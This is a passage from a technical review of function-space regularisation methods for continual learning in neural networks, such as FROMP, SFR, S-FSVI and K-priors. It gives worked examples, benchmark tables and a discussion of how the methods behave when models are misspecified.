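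Now suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, as might happen with two similar images. The inverse matrix has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. The penalties for some changes are:

| Change in the two predictions | With K⁻¹ | With the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and +0.3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| +0.3 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The penalty is smaller when both predictions change together than when only one changes, because the old data left their common level fairly uncertain but the difference between them much less so. If training on B raises one prediction by 0.3, the penalty is smallest when the other rises by 0.24.

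For a linear regression model, the penalty with K⁻¹ equals the smallest value of the weight penalty ½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d among all weight changes d that produce the same change in predictions at the anchors. The penalty with K⁻¹ is therefore zero for weight changes that don't alter those predictions. One example is the move from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, −1) in the two-weight model, for which a weight penalty with the diagonal of Σ⁻¹ is 4.5.

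For classification, FROMP compares probabilities, and the kernel becomes Λ(x) J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ Λ(x′). For small changes, the factors of Λ cancel, and the penalty is the squared change in the logit divided by twice the logit's variance v. This cancellation fails for large changes. If a memorable example goes from p = 0.5 to p = 0.001, its logit falls by 6.9. A penalty on logits with the same weighting would have a gradient of 6.9/v, but FROMP's gradient is only about 0.008/v, because the curve from logits to probabilities is nearly flat at p = 0.001. The Benjamin penalty has the same weakness because it also compares probabilities.

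### Experiments with FROMP

Pan and colleagues tested four versions of the method, using either K⁻¹ or the identity matrix, and either memorable or random examples. The benchmarks were:

- Ten permuted MNIST tasks with a single-head network and 200 stored examples per task.
- Split MNIST with a multi-head network and 40 examples per task.
- Split CIFAR, in the six-task version that Dhawan and colleagues also used, with a multi-head convolutional network and 200 examples per task.

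Final average accuracy (per cent) was as follows:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 86 | 98.9 | 73.5 |
| VCL with stored examples | 94.6 | 98.2 | 67.4 |
| FRCL, chosen inputs | 94.3 | 97.8 | – |
| Identity matrix, random examples | 87.9 | 98.5 | – |
| Identity matrix, memorable examples | 94.6 | 98.7 | 75.6 |
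| K⁻¹, random examples | 94.6 | 99.0 | – |
| FROMP (K⁻¹, memorable examples) | 94.9 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

On Split CIFAR, separate networks for each task averaged 73.6% and one network trained on all the tasks together reached 78.1%. FROMP came within two points of joint training and matched it on the last three tasks. The MNIST comparisons are less informative because several methods are within a point of each other, and the 63.1% for EWC is the same poor baseline as in Dhawan and colleagues' comparison. Titsias and colleagues took that figure from the 2017 paper that introduced VCL.

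FROMP's advantage over EWC on Split CIFAR came from learning new tasks better. Just after training on a task, its accuracy was on average 6.1 points above that of a fresh network trained on that task alone, while EWC's was only 0.2 points above. The two methods forgot about equally, with backward transfer of −2.6 points for FROMP and −2.3 for EWC, against −9.2 for VCL. A penalty on a few hundred predictions seems to leave the weights more freedom to learn than a penalty on every weight.

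In ablations on permuted MNIST, using either K⁻¹ or memorable examples alone raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.6%, and using both added only 0.3 points. The choice of examples mattered most when there were few. With ten per task on Split CIFAR, FROMP reached 70% accuracy, compared with 45% when the examples were chosen at random.

The kernel contributed less. On Split CIFAR, K⁻¹ gave 76.2% and the identity matrix 75.6%, each with a standard error of 0.4, and Pan and colleagues report no significant improvement from K⁻¹ at any memory size. A longer sequence of 11 tasks gave a similar result. The final version of the paper updated the comparisons across memory sizes with better hyperparameters, and the two matrices then performed similarly on Split CIFAR and differed slightly more on permuted MNIST. The diagonal approximation to Σ⁻¹ may partly explain the kernel's small effect, since it can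 erase differences in certainty, but Pan and colleagues did not test FROMP with a fuller matrix. The weighting is also inexact even for generalised linear models, where Khan and Swaroop's penalty, which combines prediction matching with a weight term, recovers the gradient of the past loss exactly.

Pan and colleagues also used a two-dimensional toy problem with five tasks to show how erratic a weight-space method can be. Over repeated runs, FROMP's average accuracy on the training data was 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, close to the 99.7% of joint training. VCL averaged 68% without stored examples and 92% with random ones, where the standard deviation was 10 points. Giving VCL the memorable examples from a FROMP run did not help (85%), so the choice of stored examples does not fully explain the difference. FROMP was less reliable on some variations of the problem. With ten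 times as much data, its average fell to 96.9%, while joint training stayed at 99.7%.

### SFR: a summary of all the old data

FROMP's K depends on the whole data set only through the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (Scannell, Mereu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a penalty that retains more information about the data set. The method, sparse function-space representation (SFR), describes a Gaussian process by two dual parameters per training example. The first, α_i, is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the output, and the second, β_i, is minus the second derivative. For two classes, these are y − p and p(1−p), so both are available after a forward pass.

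SFR starts from the kernel κ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/δ, which describes the network's linearisation before it has seen any data. It then chooses M inducing inputs z at random from the task and projects the dual parameters of all N examples onto them:

```
α_u = Σ_i k_i α_i        B_u = Σ_i β_i k_i k_iᵀ
```

where k_i is the vector of kernel values between example i and the inducing inputs. However large N is, the result is one vector of length M and one M × M matrix for each class. Computing them takes one pass through the data and no further optimisation. The approach builds on earlier work on Gaussian processes for sequential data, such as *Memory-Based Dual Gaussian Processes for Sequential Learning* (2023). That method also stores some past examples. Its objective equals that of training on all the data at once if the memory holds everything, and on Split MNIST a memory of 5% of the data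 was enough for satisfactory accuracy.

For continual learning, SFR stores the inducing inputs, the network's outputs there at the end of the task, and the matrix K_zz⁻¹B_uK_zz⁻¹, where K_zz is the kernel matrix of the inducing inputs. If d is the vector of changes in the outputs at these inputs, the penalty for one old task is

```
(τ/2M) dᵀ K_zz⁻¹ B_u K_zz⁻¹ d  =  (τ/2M) Σ_i β_i (k_iᵀ K_zz⁻¹ d)²
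```

On the right-hand side, k_iᵀK_zz⁻¹d is the Gaussian-process estimate of how much the output has changed at old example i, given the changes at the inducing inputs. For a two-class network, half its square times β_i approximates KL(old‖new) at that example to second order. The penalty therefore uses the M inducing inputs to estimate the divergence summed over all N old examples.

Suppose there is a single inducing input z with κ(z, z) = 1, and the task has three examples with p = 0.5, so β = 0.25. One example is z itself, and the other two have kernel values of 0.8 and 0.5 with z. The weight on a squared change at z is then 0.25 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.25) = 0.47. If the other two had kernel values of 0 with z, the weight would be 0.25. An inducing input with many examples near it therefore constrains the network more than one with few.

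A test outside continual learning supports using all the data. On CIFAR-10, Scannell and colleagues built a Gaussian process from a trained network with 2,048 inducing inputs. It reached 78.4% accuracy, slightly above the network's 77.0%. A Gaussian process that used only those 2,048 examples reached 66.4%.

Their continual-learning tests used single-head networks, which makes Split MNIST and Split Fashion-MNIST (the same format with pictures of clothing) class-incremental. FROMP's original tests on split data sets were all multi-head. Final accuracy (per cent), with the number of stored examples per task, was as follows:

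| Method | Split MNIST, 40 | Split MNIST, 200 | Split Fashion-MNIST, 200 | Permuted MNIST, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 88.4 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 85.3 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| FROMP | 75.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 94.9 |
| SFR with the identity matrix | 87.5 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 95.0 |
| SFR | 89.2 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 95.6 |

Using SFR's matrix instead of the identity matrix raised accuracy in every column, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and helped most with the fewest anchors. But most of the accuracy came from matching outputs at random anchors without weighting. This penalty beat FROMP by 12 points on Split MNIST with 40 examples. One likely reason is that SFR compares logits and FROMP compares probabilities, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network assigns almost all probability to new classes. The two methods also choose anchors differently, and the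 experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. A later section covers other class-incremental tests of FROMP.

Dual parameters also let a trained model incorporate new data without retraining, by adding the new examples' terms to α_u and B_u. On a protein regression data set, this lowered the average negative log-probability of held-out data from 0.42 to 0.15 in 0.8 seconds, while retraining on all the data took 31 seconds to reach 0.14. In initial experiments on images, the same update did not improve predictions. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the kernel is inaccurate away from the training data, and note that the linearisation around the old weights becomes outdated as new data arrive.

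## Variational methods that learn a distribution over functions

FROMP and SFR first train a network and then work out its uncertainty from the curvature of the loss at the final weights. Variational methods train a distribution over networks, so training fits the variances as well as the means to the data. The main method of this kind for continual learning, sequential function-space variational inference (S-FSVI), penalises changes in the distribution of the network's outputs, whereas an older method penalises changes in the distribution of its weights.

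### The old posterior becomes the new prior

Write D_1 to D_t for the data of the tasks so far. If the tasks are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule has a recursive form:

```
p(θ | D_1, …, D_t)  ∝  p(D_t | θ) · p(θ | D_1, …, D_(t−1))
```

The posterior after the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the new one, so the old data are no longer needed. Huszár's three tasks, with losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², correspond to observing 0, 1 and 2 with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Starting from a flat prior, the posterior has mean 0 and variance 1 after the first task, mean 0.5 and variance 1/2 after the second, and mean 1 and variance 1/3 after the third. Observing all three values at once gives the same final posterior. Exact sequential inference therefore agrees with joint inference, although both can predict badly if the model is misspecified.

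For a neural network, the posterior has no usable formula. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, replace it after each task with the closest member of a simpler family, which has an independent Gaussian for each weight. Their method, VCL, maximises

```
E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) ] − KL( q_t(θ) ‖ q_(t−1)(θ) )
```

The first term is the fit to the new task, averaged over weights drawn from q_t. The second penalises q_t's distance from the distribution at the end of the previous task, also averaged over weights drawn from q_t. If a weight had variance s in that earlier distribution, moving its mean by d adds d²/(2s) to the penalty. This is EWC's penalty with a learned 1/s in place of the scaled Fisher information.

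VCL is exact if the true posterior belongs to the chosen family at every step. Otherwise, Nguyen and colleagues warn, the errors of repeated approximation may accumulate and cause forgetting. An example is the two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with a standard Gaussian prior and unit noise. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 1, and task B has input (1, 0) and target 2. After both tasks, the exact posterior mean predicts 1.00 on each input. VCL with independent Gaussians discards the correlation between w₁ and w₂ after task A. After task B, it predicts 1.22 on A and 0.89 on B, both further from the targets than the exact predictions.

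To limit such errors, VCL can keep a small set of examples from each task, called a coreset. It leaves these out of the distribution it carries forward and uses them in a final update just before prediction. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that this order keeps VCL from counting any example twice.

### The same step over function values

The weights affect the likelihood only through the function they produce, so Bayes' rule holds in the same form with f in place of θ. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged but can move the weights a long way. The swap therefore affects a divergence between distributions over weights but not one between distributions over functions.

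Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, introduced S-FSVI on this basis. It still stores a mean and a variance for every weight, but it applies the penalty to the function values that they imply. Its objective for task t is

```
E_q[ log p(D_t | f) ] − KL( q_t(f) ‖ q_(t−1)(f) )
```

The distribution of a network's outputs has no closed form even when the weights are Gaussian, so S-FSVI linearises the network around the mean weights μ, which makes the output at x approximately Gaussian. As in Khan and colleagues' conversion, the mean is m(x) = f(x; μ) and the variance is v(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, but Σ is now the learned diagonal covariance of the weights. The linearisation comes from Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, who note that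 it is more accurate when the weights have small variances. For example, in the model f(x) = a·b·x, where a and b are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the linearised variance at x = 1 is 2s² and the true variance is 2s² + s⁴. These are 0.0200 and 0.0201 at s = 0.1, but 2 and 3 at s = 1.

S-FSVI computes the divergence only at a set of anchor inputs, which it calls context points. In the simplified version used for the experiments, it also ignores covariances between anchors and between outputs. The penalty is then a sum, over anchors and output units, of

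```
½ [ log(v_old / v_new) + v_new / v_old − 1 + (m_new − m_old)² / v_old ]
```

The last part resembles FROMP's penalty but omits the covariances between anchors. The other parts penalise changes in the variance. If the mean stays the same, the penalty is 0.32 when the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and 0.81 when it rises from 0.25 to 1.

Each training step draws several sets of weights from the current distribution to estimate the fit to the new data. It then computes means and Jacobians at the anchors, under both the old and the current distributions, and updates the mean and variance of every weight. The simplified penalty needs no matrix inversion, and its time and memory grow linearly with the number of anchors and weights. Computing Jacobians for every output at every anchor still takes a lot of computation.

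### What learned variances add to a Laplace covariance

Rudner and colleagues show that FROMP's objective is S-FSVI's with two changes: the old covariance comes from a Laplace approximation, and the new distribution is a single point, which removes the terms that compare variances. The proof is for raw outputs, whereas in practice FROMP compares class probabilities. FRCL corresponds to S-FSVI with only the last layer random, plus a penalty on the weights.

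The difference matters most for confident predictions. A Laplace approximation uses the curvature at one point, but when variational inference fits a Gaussian over weights, the optimal inverse variance depends on the curvature averaged over that Gaussian. For a two-class output with a logit of 4.6, or p = 0.99, the curvature p(1−p) is 0.0099. Averaged over a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 around that logit, it is about 0.033. The average includes logits where the network would be less confident, so a well-fitted example keeps more influence on the penalty.

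In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so learning the variances changes nothing. In the two-weight model, S-FSVI with independent weights therefore has the same weakness as FROMP's diagonal approximation.

### Experiments and ablations

Rudner and colleagues stored 40 randomly chosen examples per task in the multi-head tests and 200 in the single-head ones, and drew 40 anchors at each step. Most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers. Final accuracy (per cent) was as follows:

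| Method | Split MNIST, multi-head | Split Fashion-MNIST, multi-head | Permuted MNIST, single-head | Split MNIST, single-head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL, no stored examples | 97.0 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 17.7 |
| VCL with stored examples | 98.4 | 98.6 | 93.0 | 32.1 |
| FRCL | 97.8 | 97.3 | 94.3 | – |
| FROMP | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 35.3 |
| S-FSVI | 99.5 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 92.9 |
| S-FSVI, larger network | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
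| S-FSVI, one stored example per class | – | – | 89.6 | 51.4 |
| S-FSVI, anchors from the new task only | 99.6 | 99.5 | 84.1 | 20.2 |

S-FSVI's 58-point lead over FROMP in the last column is misleading because FROMP had only 40 stored examples per task, against 200 for S-FSVI. Scannell and colleagues later reported a result for FROMP with 200 examples, which reduces the lead to about three points. Some of the remaining lead may come from comparing raw outputs instead of probabilities, as with SFR.

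The last two rows show how much accuracy depends on the choice of anchors. The new task's own inputs work as anchors in the multi-head setting, and did slightly better than stored examples on the two split benchmarks. They fail in the class-incremental setting, as Learning without Forgetting does, but storing a single example per class raises accuracy from 20.2% to 51.4%.

Storing examples mattered much more than how they were chosen. Rudner and colleagues compared sampling them uniformly, in proportion to the entropy of the predictions, and in proportion to the divergence between the posterior and prior predictions. No sampling method was consistently better, whereas FROMP depended heavily on how the examples were chosen when it stored few of them.

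Anchors can also be noise. For the first task on MNIST there are no earlier inputs, so S-FSVI draws images with random pixels and pulls the network's outputs on them towards zero, which means equal probabilities for all classes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Rudner and colleagues added noise anchors on every task. The network then stayed uncertain away from the data, which they argue makes later tasks easier to learn.

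Gains were smaller on the harder benchmarks. On the six-task version of Split CIFAR, S-FSVI reached 77.6% and FROMP 76.2%. Backward transfer was almost identical (−2.5 and −2.6 points), but accuracy just after learning each task was 7.3 points above that of a fresh network for S-FSVI and 6.1 points above for FROMP. On the 50 alphabets of Omniglot, with two stored examples per character, S-FSVI reached 83.3% and FRCL 81.5%. The standard deviations over five task orders were 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. Rudner and colleagues could not reproduce the FRCL result with its published code and used the higher published figure.

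None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the learned variances, because S-FSVI and FROMP also differ in how they choose examples and which outputs they compare. Rudner and colleagues tested the learned covariance against an identity matrix within S-FSVI, and they present the result as evidence that the variances are useful. That test did not include the Laplace covariance that FROMP uses.

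### When the divergence is infinite

A KL divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to a set of outcomes that has probability zero under the second. This happens easily with distributions over functions. Suppose f(x) = wx with a Gaussian weight w. The outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are w and 2w, so they lie on a line in the plane. A Gaussian process with a typical smooth kernel spreads the same two outputs over the whole plane and gives the line probability zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite, even if their predictions look similar.

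In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove that, for nearly all networks in use, the divergence from any non-degenerate Gaussian process is infinite in both directions. The objective therefore has the same value for good and bad approximations. The divergence is infinite because the outputs that a model with k weights can produce at k + 1 inputs have zero volume among all possible outputs. It is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer each but different widths. Along any one input direction, a network with m hidden units produces a function with m + 1 straight pieces, so the width can be worked out from the number of pieces.

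Burt and colleagues show that if two distributions over functions come from the same architecture, the divergence between them is at most the divergence between the corresponding weight distributions, which is finite for Gaussians. S-FSVI meets this condition from the second task on, because its prior is its own earlier posterior. On the first MNIST task it places a Gaussian prior directly on the function values, so the guarantee does not apply, and the penalty is finite only because it is computed at a finite set of anchors.

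Finite precision can also break the guarantee. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, found that numerical errors made training unstable even with a prior from the same architecture. They add a small constant to the diagonal of both covariance matrices, which keeps the divergence finite for any pair of Gaussian processes and so allows informative priors. On ocean currents measured by drifting buoys, their mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.034 for the method that S-FSVI builds on and 0.013 for a plain Gaussian process. They did not test continual learning. S-FSVI's simplified penalty uses only individual variances, so it avoids inverting nearly singular matrices but ignores the correlations between anchors.

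This difficulty still affects new methods. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) requires the approximating family to be compatible with the reference distribution, and *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) notes that the full divergence between processes is rarely available.

### The price of a finite set of inputs

Sun and colleagues proved in 2018 that the full divergence equals the largest value obtainable at any finite set of inputs, so any particular set gives an underestimate. They replaced the maximum with an average over random sets. Rudner, Chen and colleagues take the largest value over a few random sets at each step, an estimator they describe as crude.

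Underestimating the divergence makes the penalty weaker than Bayes' rule requires. Burt and colleagues showed that, in linear regression with a fixed set of inputs, the penalty acts on the mean weights only in directions that change the predictions at those inputs. In all other directions, the model fits the data without this penalty.

In the two-weight example, the independent Gaussians give the output at (1, 1) a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 1 after task A. Training on B with that input as the only anchor ends at mean weights (2, −1.33). The prediction on A stays at 0.67, whereas VCL let it drift to 1.22. But the prediction on B becomes exactly 2, matching a single noisy label, and its variance shrinks to zero. The exact posterior there has mean 1 and variance 0.4. Adding B's input as a second anchor brings the prediction on B back to 0.89.

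Burt and colleagues measured the effect on problems whose exact posterior they could compute. In one, a model with 20 features fitted 40 noisy observations, with the divergence evaluated at ten inputs. All the approximate methods overfitted to some degree. Drawing new inputs at every step, rather than using a fixed set, came closest to the exact posterior. Adding the gradient estimator that Sun and colleagues use for networks without a closed-form density made the results worse.

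### Successors from 2025

Two methods from the same three researchers each replace one of S-FSVI's approximations.

*Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (Zhu, Hao and Kuruoğlu, 2025) approximates the posterior with a weighted sum of Gaussians, because a network's posterior usually has several separate peaks and a single Gaussian can match only one of them. Each component needs its own means and variances, so storage grows with the number of components. The divergence between two mixtures also has no closed form, so the penalty needs a further approximation. Zhu, Hao and Kuruoğlu test two variants. The prior-focused variant uses the old posterior as the prior, as S-FSVI does, while the likelihood-focused variant keeps the original prior and includes the old tasks through a likelihood term.

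Their replication is at least as informative as the new method. In their runs, S-FSVI reached only about 41% accuracy on single-head Split MNIST, compared with the published 92.9%. Plain replay of stored examples remained competitive with the variational methods. If the 41% is due to the method rather than a difference in set-up, S-FSVI loses most of its advantage in the class-incremental setting.

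The second method, presented in *Monte Carlo Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning* (Hao, Zhu and Kuruoglu, 2025), removes the linearisation and so needs no Jacobian. It draws 30 sets of weights from the old distribution and 30 from the current one, and runs the anchors through all 60 networks. For each anchor and output unit, it summarises each group of outputs with a Gaussian, Laplace or Cauchy distribution and penalises the distance between the two summaries. Hao, Zhu and Kuruoglu tested the KL divergence with all three distributions, and the Wasserstein distance with the Gaussian only. For a single output, the square of that Wasserstein distance is (m_new − m_old)² + (σ_new − σ_old)², where m is the mean and σ is the standard deviation.

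Accuracy (per cent) on the single-head MNIST benchmarks and on multi-head Split CIFAR was as follows, with the number of stored examples per task in the headings:

| Method | Split MNIST, 40 | Split MNIST, 200 | Split Fashion-MNIST, 200 | Split CIFAR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROMP | 75.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 76.2 |
| S-FSVI | 84.5 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| Monte Carlo, Gaussian, KL | 82.4 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 72.5 |
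| Monte Carlo, Gaussian, Wasserstein | 83.3 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| Monte Carlo, Laplace, KL | 84.9 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Monte Carlo, Cauchy, KL | 65.8 | 89.6 | 33.1 | 67.8 |

On all three MNIST benchmarks, the best Monte Carlo version trained faster and used less GPU memory than S-FSVI. Its lead in accuracy is doubtful because it is at most 1.6 points, a different version scores highest in each column of the results table, and Hao and colleagues report the best result over 34 values of λ. They used published figures for S-FSVI, including the 92.9% that the same group had failed to reproduce. The table also leaves out SFR, although they took baselines from the paper that introduced it. SFR scored higher than every Monte Carlo version on all three benchmarks.

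On Split CIFAR, the Monte Carlo versions scored at least four points lower than S-FSVI. They also forgot far more, with backward transfer of about −8 points or worse, compared with −2.5 for S-FSVI. Hao and colleagues suspect that 30 samples are too few to describe the outputs of a larger network. They found that varying the number of samples between 5 and 100 made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, but did not report the same test on CIFAR, where the shortfall occurred.

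The Wasserstein distance does not divide by the old variance, so it penalises a change in an uncertain prediction as much as the same change in a certain one. It did better than the Gaussian KL penalty on three of the four benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth, with differences of about one point or less. In these tests, weighting the change in each prediction by its uncertainty brought no visible gain.

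## Predictive uncertainty when the model fits the data poorly

Every function-space penalty described so far takes the old network's predictions as its target. If the old network fitted its data poorly, the penalty also preserves its errors. A network may fit poorly because training stopped early, or because it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the process that produced the data. When the fit is poor, the variances that some methods attach to the old predictions are also doubtful, because they come from the same model.

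### Matching old predictions or replaying labels

For one stored example with true label y (1 or 0) and a two-class network with a single logit, the gradients of replay and of a function-space penalty with respect to the weights are

```
replaying the label:       J(x)ᵀ (p_new − y)
matching the prediction:   J(x)ᵀ (p_new − p_old)
replay minus matching:     J(x)ᵀ (p_old − y)
```

The difference is the Jacobian times the old network's residual, so the two methods agree wherever the old network fitted the labels exactly.

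Suppose the old network gave label 1 a probability of 0.8 on inputs where the label is 1 in 95% of cases, and training on B has lowered this to 0.6. Leaving out the Jacobian, matching gives a gradient of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and replay gives 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35 on average. Matching raises the probability only to 0.8, which preserves the old network's misfit, while replay raises it to 0.95. If training on B had instead improved the prediction to 0.9, matching would pull it back to 0.8.

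Replay has this advantage only on average, because each stored example carries a single label rather than the true rate of 0.95. With n stored examples, the average label typically differs from the true rate by about 0.22/√n, while the old prediction differs from it by 0.15 regardless of n. The old prediction is therefore the better target with one or two stored examples, and the labels are better with three or more.

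A large residual can also mean the label is wrong. Khan and Swaroop show that knowledge distillation contains the same residual term, which pushes the new network away from the labels that the old one failed to fit. They suggest this may be why distilled networks sometimes do better than networks trained from scratch. Whether preserving the residuals helps or harms therefore depends on why the old network had them.

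### When matching is exact

In a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, the output is a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x) passed through a fixed function. Khan and Swaroop proved that for these models a penalty can replace the old data exactly, however badly the model fits. Their penalty is called a knowledge-adaptation prior, or K-prior. It matches the old predictions at all past inputs and adds a weight term with the same strength δ as the penalty on squared weights in the original training:

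```
K(θ)  = Σ_i ℓ(p_old,i , p_θ,i) + (δ/2) ‖θ − θ_A‖²

∇K(θ) = Σ_i φ_i (p_θ,i − p_old,i) + δ(θ − θ_A)
      = [ Σ_i φ_i (p_θ,i − y_i) + δθ ] − [ Σ_i φ_i (p_old,i − y_i) + δθ_A ]
```

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss with the old prediction in place of the label. Adding and subtracting the labels gives the last line. Its first bracket is the gradient of the old training loss at the current weights, the gradient that training on all the data would use. The second bracket is the same gradient at θ_A, which is zero because training on A ended at a minimum. Individual residuals can still be large there, since only their weighted sum has to balance the weight term.

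A logistic regression with a single parameter, which gives every input the same probability, illustrates the cancellation. Suppose task A has two equally large groups of inputs, with label rates of 0.95 and 0.65, and δ is zero. The model's best prediction is then 0.8 for both groups. If the current prediction is p, replaying all the labels gives a gradient proportional to (p − 0.95) + (p − 0.65), and matching the old prediction of 0.8 gives 2(p − 0.8), which is the same. Predicting 0.8 is the best compromise available to this model, even though it is too low for the first group.

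The two methods differ again when the memory is limited. If it holds only the first group, replay pulls the prediction to 0.95, while matching keeps it at 0.8, where training on all of A would leave it. More generally, matching on a subset of the inputs leaves out the gradient Σ φ_i (p_θ,i − p_old,i), summed over the examples not in memory. This sum is zero at the old weights and grows only as predictions drift. Replay leaves out Σ φ_i (p_θ,i − y_i), which is generally not zero even at the old weights. Matching is therefore the safer choice for a misspecified model with a small memory, if the aim is to reproduce joint training.

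Anchors for matching predictions need no labels, so they can be artificial. Khan and Swaroop show that a K-prior can in theory reconstruct the past gradient perfectly from anchors built from the singular vectors of the feature matrix, though they consider this hard to do in practice. Swaroop (2022) explains in *Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks* that K-priors, which generalise FROMP, were developed because FROMP is inexact on generalised linear models.

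The experiments compared K-priors with full retraining and with replay from the same memory. One task was telling odd from even handwritten digits in the USPS data set, which has 7,291 training images. When the new data were all the images of the digit 9, a logistic regression with a K-prior stayed close to full retraining with a small fraction of the old data. Across the small problems, K-priors mostly needed 2–5% of the old data. When the task was to remove the digit 8 from what the model had learned, the K-prior stayed close to 90% accuracy with 5% of the data, while replay needed 10% to do the same.

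The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of replay. Both methods used the examples that the old model was least sure about, and Serra and colleagues found that such examples work poorly as a memory for replay. Khan and Swaroop left randomly chosen memories out of the comparison, and say that these often gave much worse results.

They also tested a quadratic weight penalty that used the full curvature matrix instead of only its diagonal. It worked well when the new data resembled the old but badly when the new data introduced a new digit. For a generalised linear model, this penalty is the K-prior with each example's curvature fixed at its old value, so it becomes inaccurate when predictions change a lot.

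### The error that remains in a deep network

In a deep network the Jacobian takes the place of the fixed features, and it changes as the weights move. The same algebra then leaves a remainder:

```
∇K(θ) = (gradient of the old training loss at θ)
        − Σ_i [ J_θ(x_i) − J_A(x_i) ]ᵀ (p_old,i − y_i)
```

J_A is the Jacobian at the old weights. The remainder is the change in the Jacobian times the old residual, so it is zero if the old network fitted every label or if the Jacobian has not changed. A generalised linear model meets the second condition, but a misspecified deep network meets neither.

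When a model fits the old data poorly, matching its old outputs can give a different gradient from the old loss, as a model with one weight w shows. Suppose its outputs at two inputs are w and w², the targets are 0 and 1.5, and the loss is half the squared error. Training can end at w = 1, with residuals of 1 and −0.5. If training on B then moves the weight to 1.5, the gradient of the old loss is 1.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75. Matching the old outputs gives 0.5 × 1 + 1.25 × 3 = 4.25, because it compares both outputs with their old value of 1 instead of with the targets. The Jacobian at the second input has grown from 2 to 3, and this change times the residual of −0.5 accounts for the gap of 0.5. Here matching pulls too hard towards the old weight, but with other targets it could pull too weakly.

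The remedy is to bring the labels back, but not by replay alone. For a memory that holds only some of the old examples, the past gradient is approximately

```
Σ_memory [ J_θᵀ (p_new − p_old) + (J_θ − J_A)ᵀ r ] + (H + δI)(θ − θ_A)
```

where r is the old residual and H is the curvature contributed by the examples outside the memory. The first term is prediction matching, and the last is a quadratic weight penalty like EWC's. The middle term corrects the remainder and needs the true labels. Matching and correction together equal label replay minus a constant, namely the gradient that the same labels produced at the old weights. In the two-group example, replaying only the first group gives p − 0.95, and subtracting its gradient at the old weights, 0.8 − 0.95, leaves p − 0.8. The omitted examples had balanced that constant in the original training, so replay without the subtraction pulls the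 network towards whatever the memory happens to contain.

Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past*, combined a quadratic weight penalty, prediction matching and label replay on this principle. In task-incremental tests on Split CIFAR, Split TinyImageNet and ImageNet-1000, the combination reached more than 80% of the accuracy of joint training while storing less than 10% of the old data. Khan (2024), in *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*, gives the details for ImageNet. The data set has about 1.2 million images, here split into ten tasks of 100 classes, and the network had about 11 million weights. The memory ranged from 200 to 10,000 images per task, the larger figure being 7.5% of the data. The results changed with the size of the memory:

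- Prediction matching alone did poorly with a small memory. It improved until the memory held 3.8% of the data and then got worse.
- Adding the weight penalty helped with small memories but not with large ones.
- Adding label replay as well gave a large improvement at the largest memory, and the full combination did well at every size.

The decline of pure matching would be expected if each stored example added some error of the kind derived above. Daxberger and colleagues hypothesise this explanation, but the results do not test it directly, since replay could help for other reasons. Khan and Swaroop earlier found a similar shortfall on CIFAR-10 when they added a random tenth of the training data to a network trained on the rest. The K-prior beat replay but stayed well short of full retraining even with half the old data in memory, although a distillation temperature narrowed the gap. In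 his slides, Khan warns against methods that work entirely in function space, because they assume a linear model and ignore label noise. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) extends K-priors to more flexible posteriors, so that the penalty can match gradients and Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) as well as predictions.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* reports that networks temporarily forget a substantial amount at the start of a new task even when the approximation to the joint loss is perfect. A penalty that better approximates the past loss therefore improves the solution that training moves towards, but does not prevent this temporary forgetting.

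### What the variance does

A poor fit also affects the penalty through the variance that a method assigns to each old prediction. The Gaussian divergence divides the squared change in a prediction by twice the variance s², so moving a prediction by 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 at s = 1 and 50 at s = 0.1.

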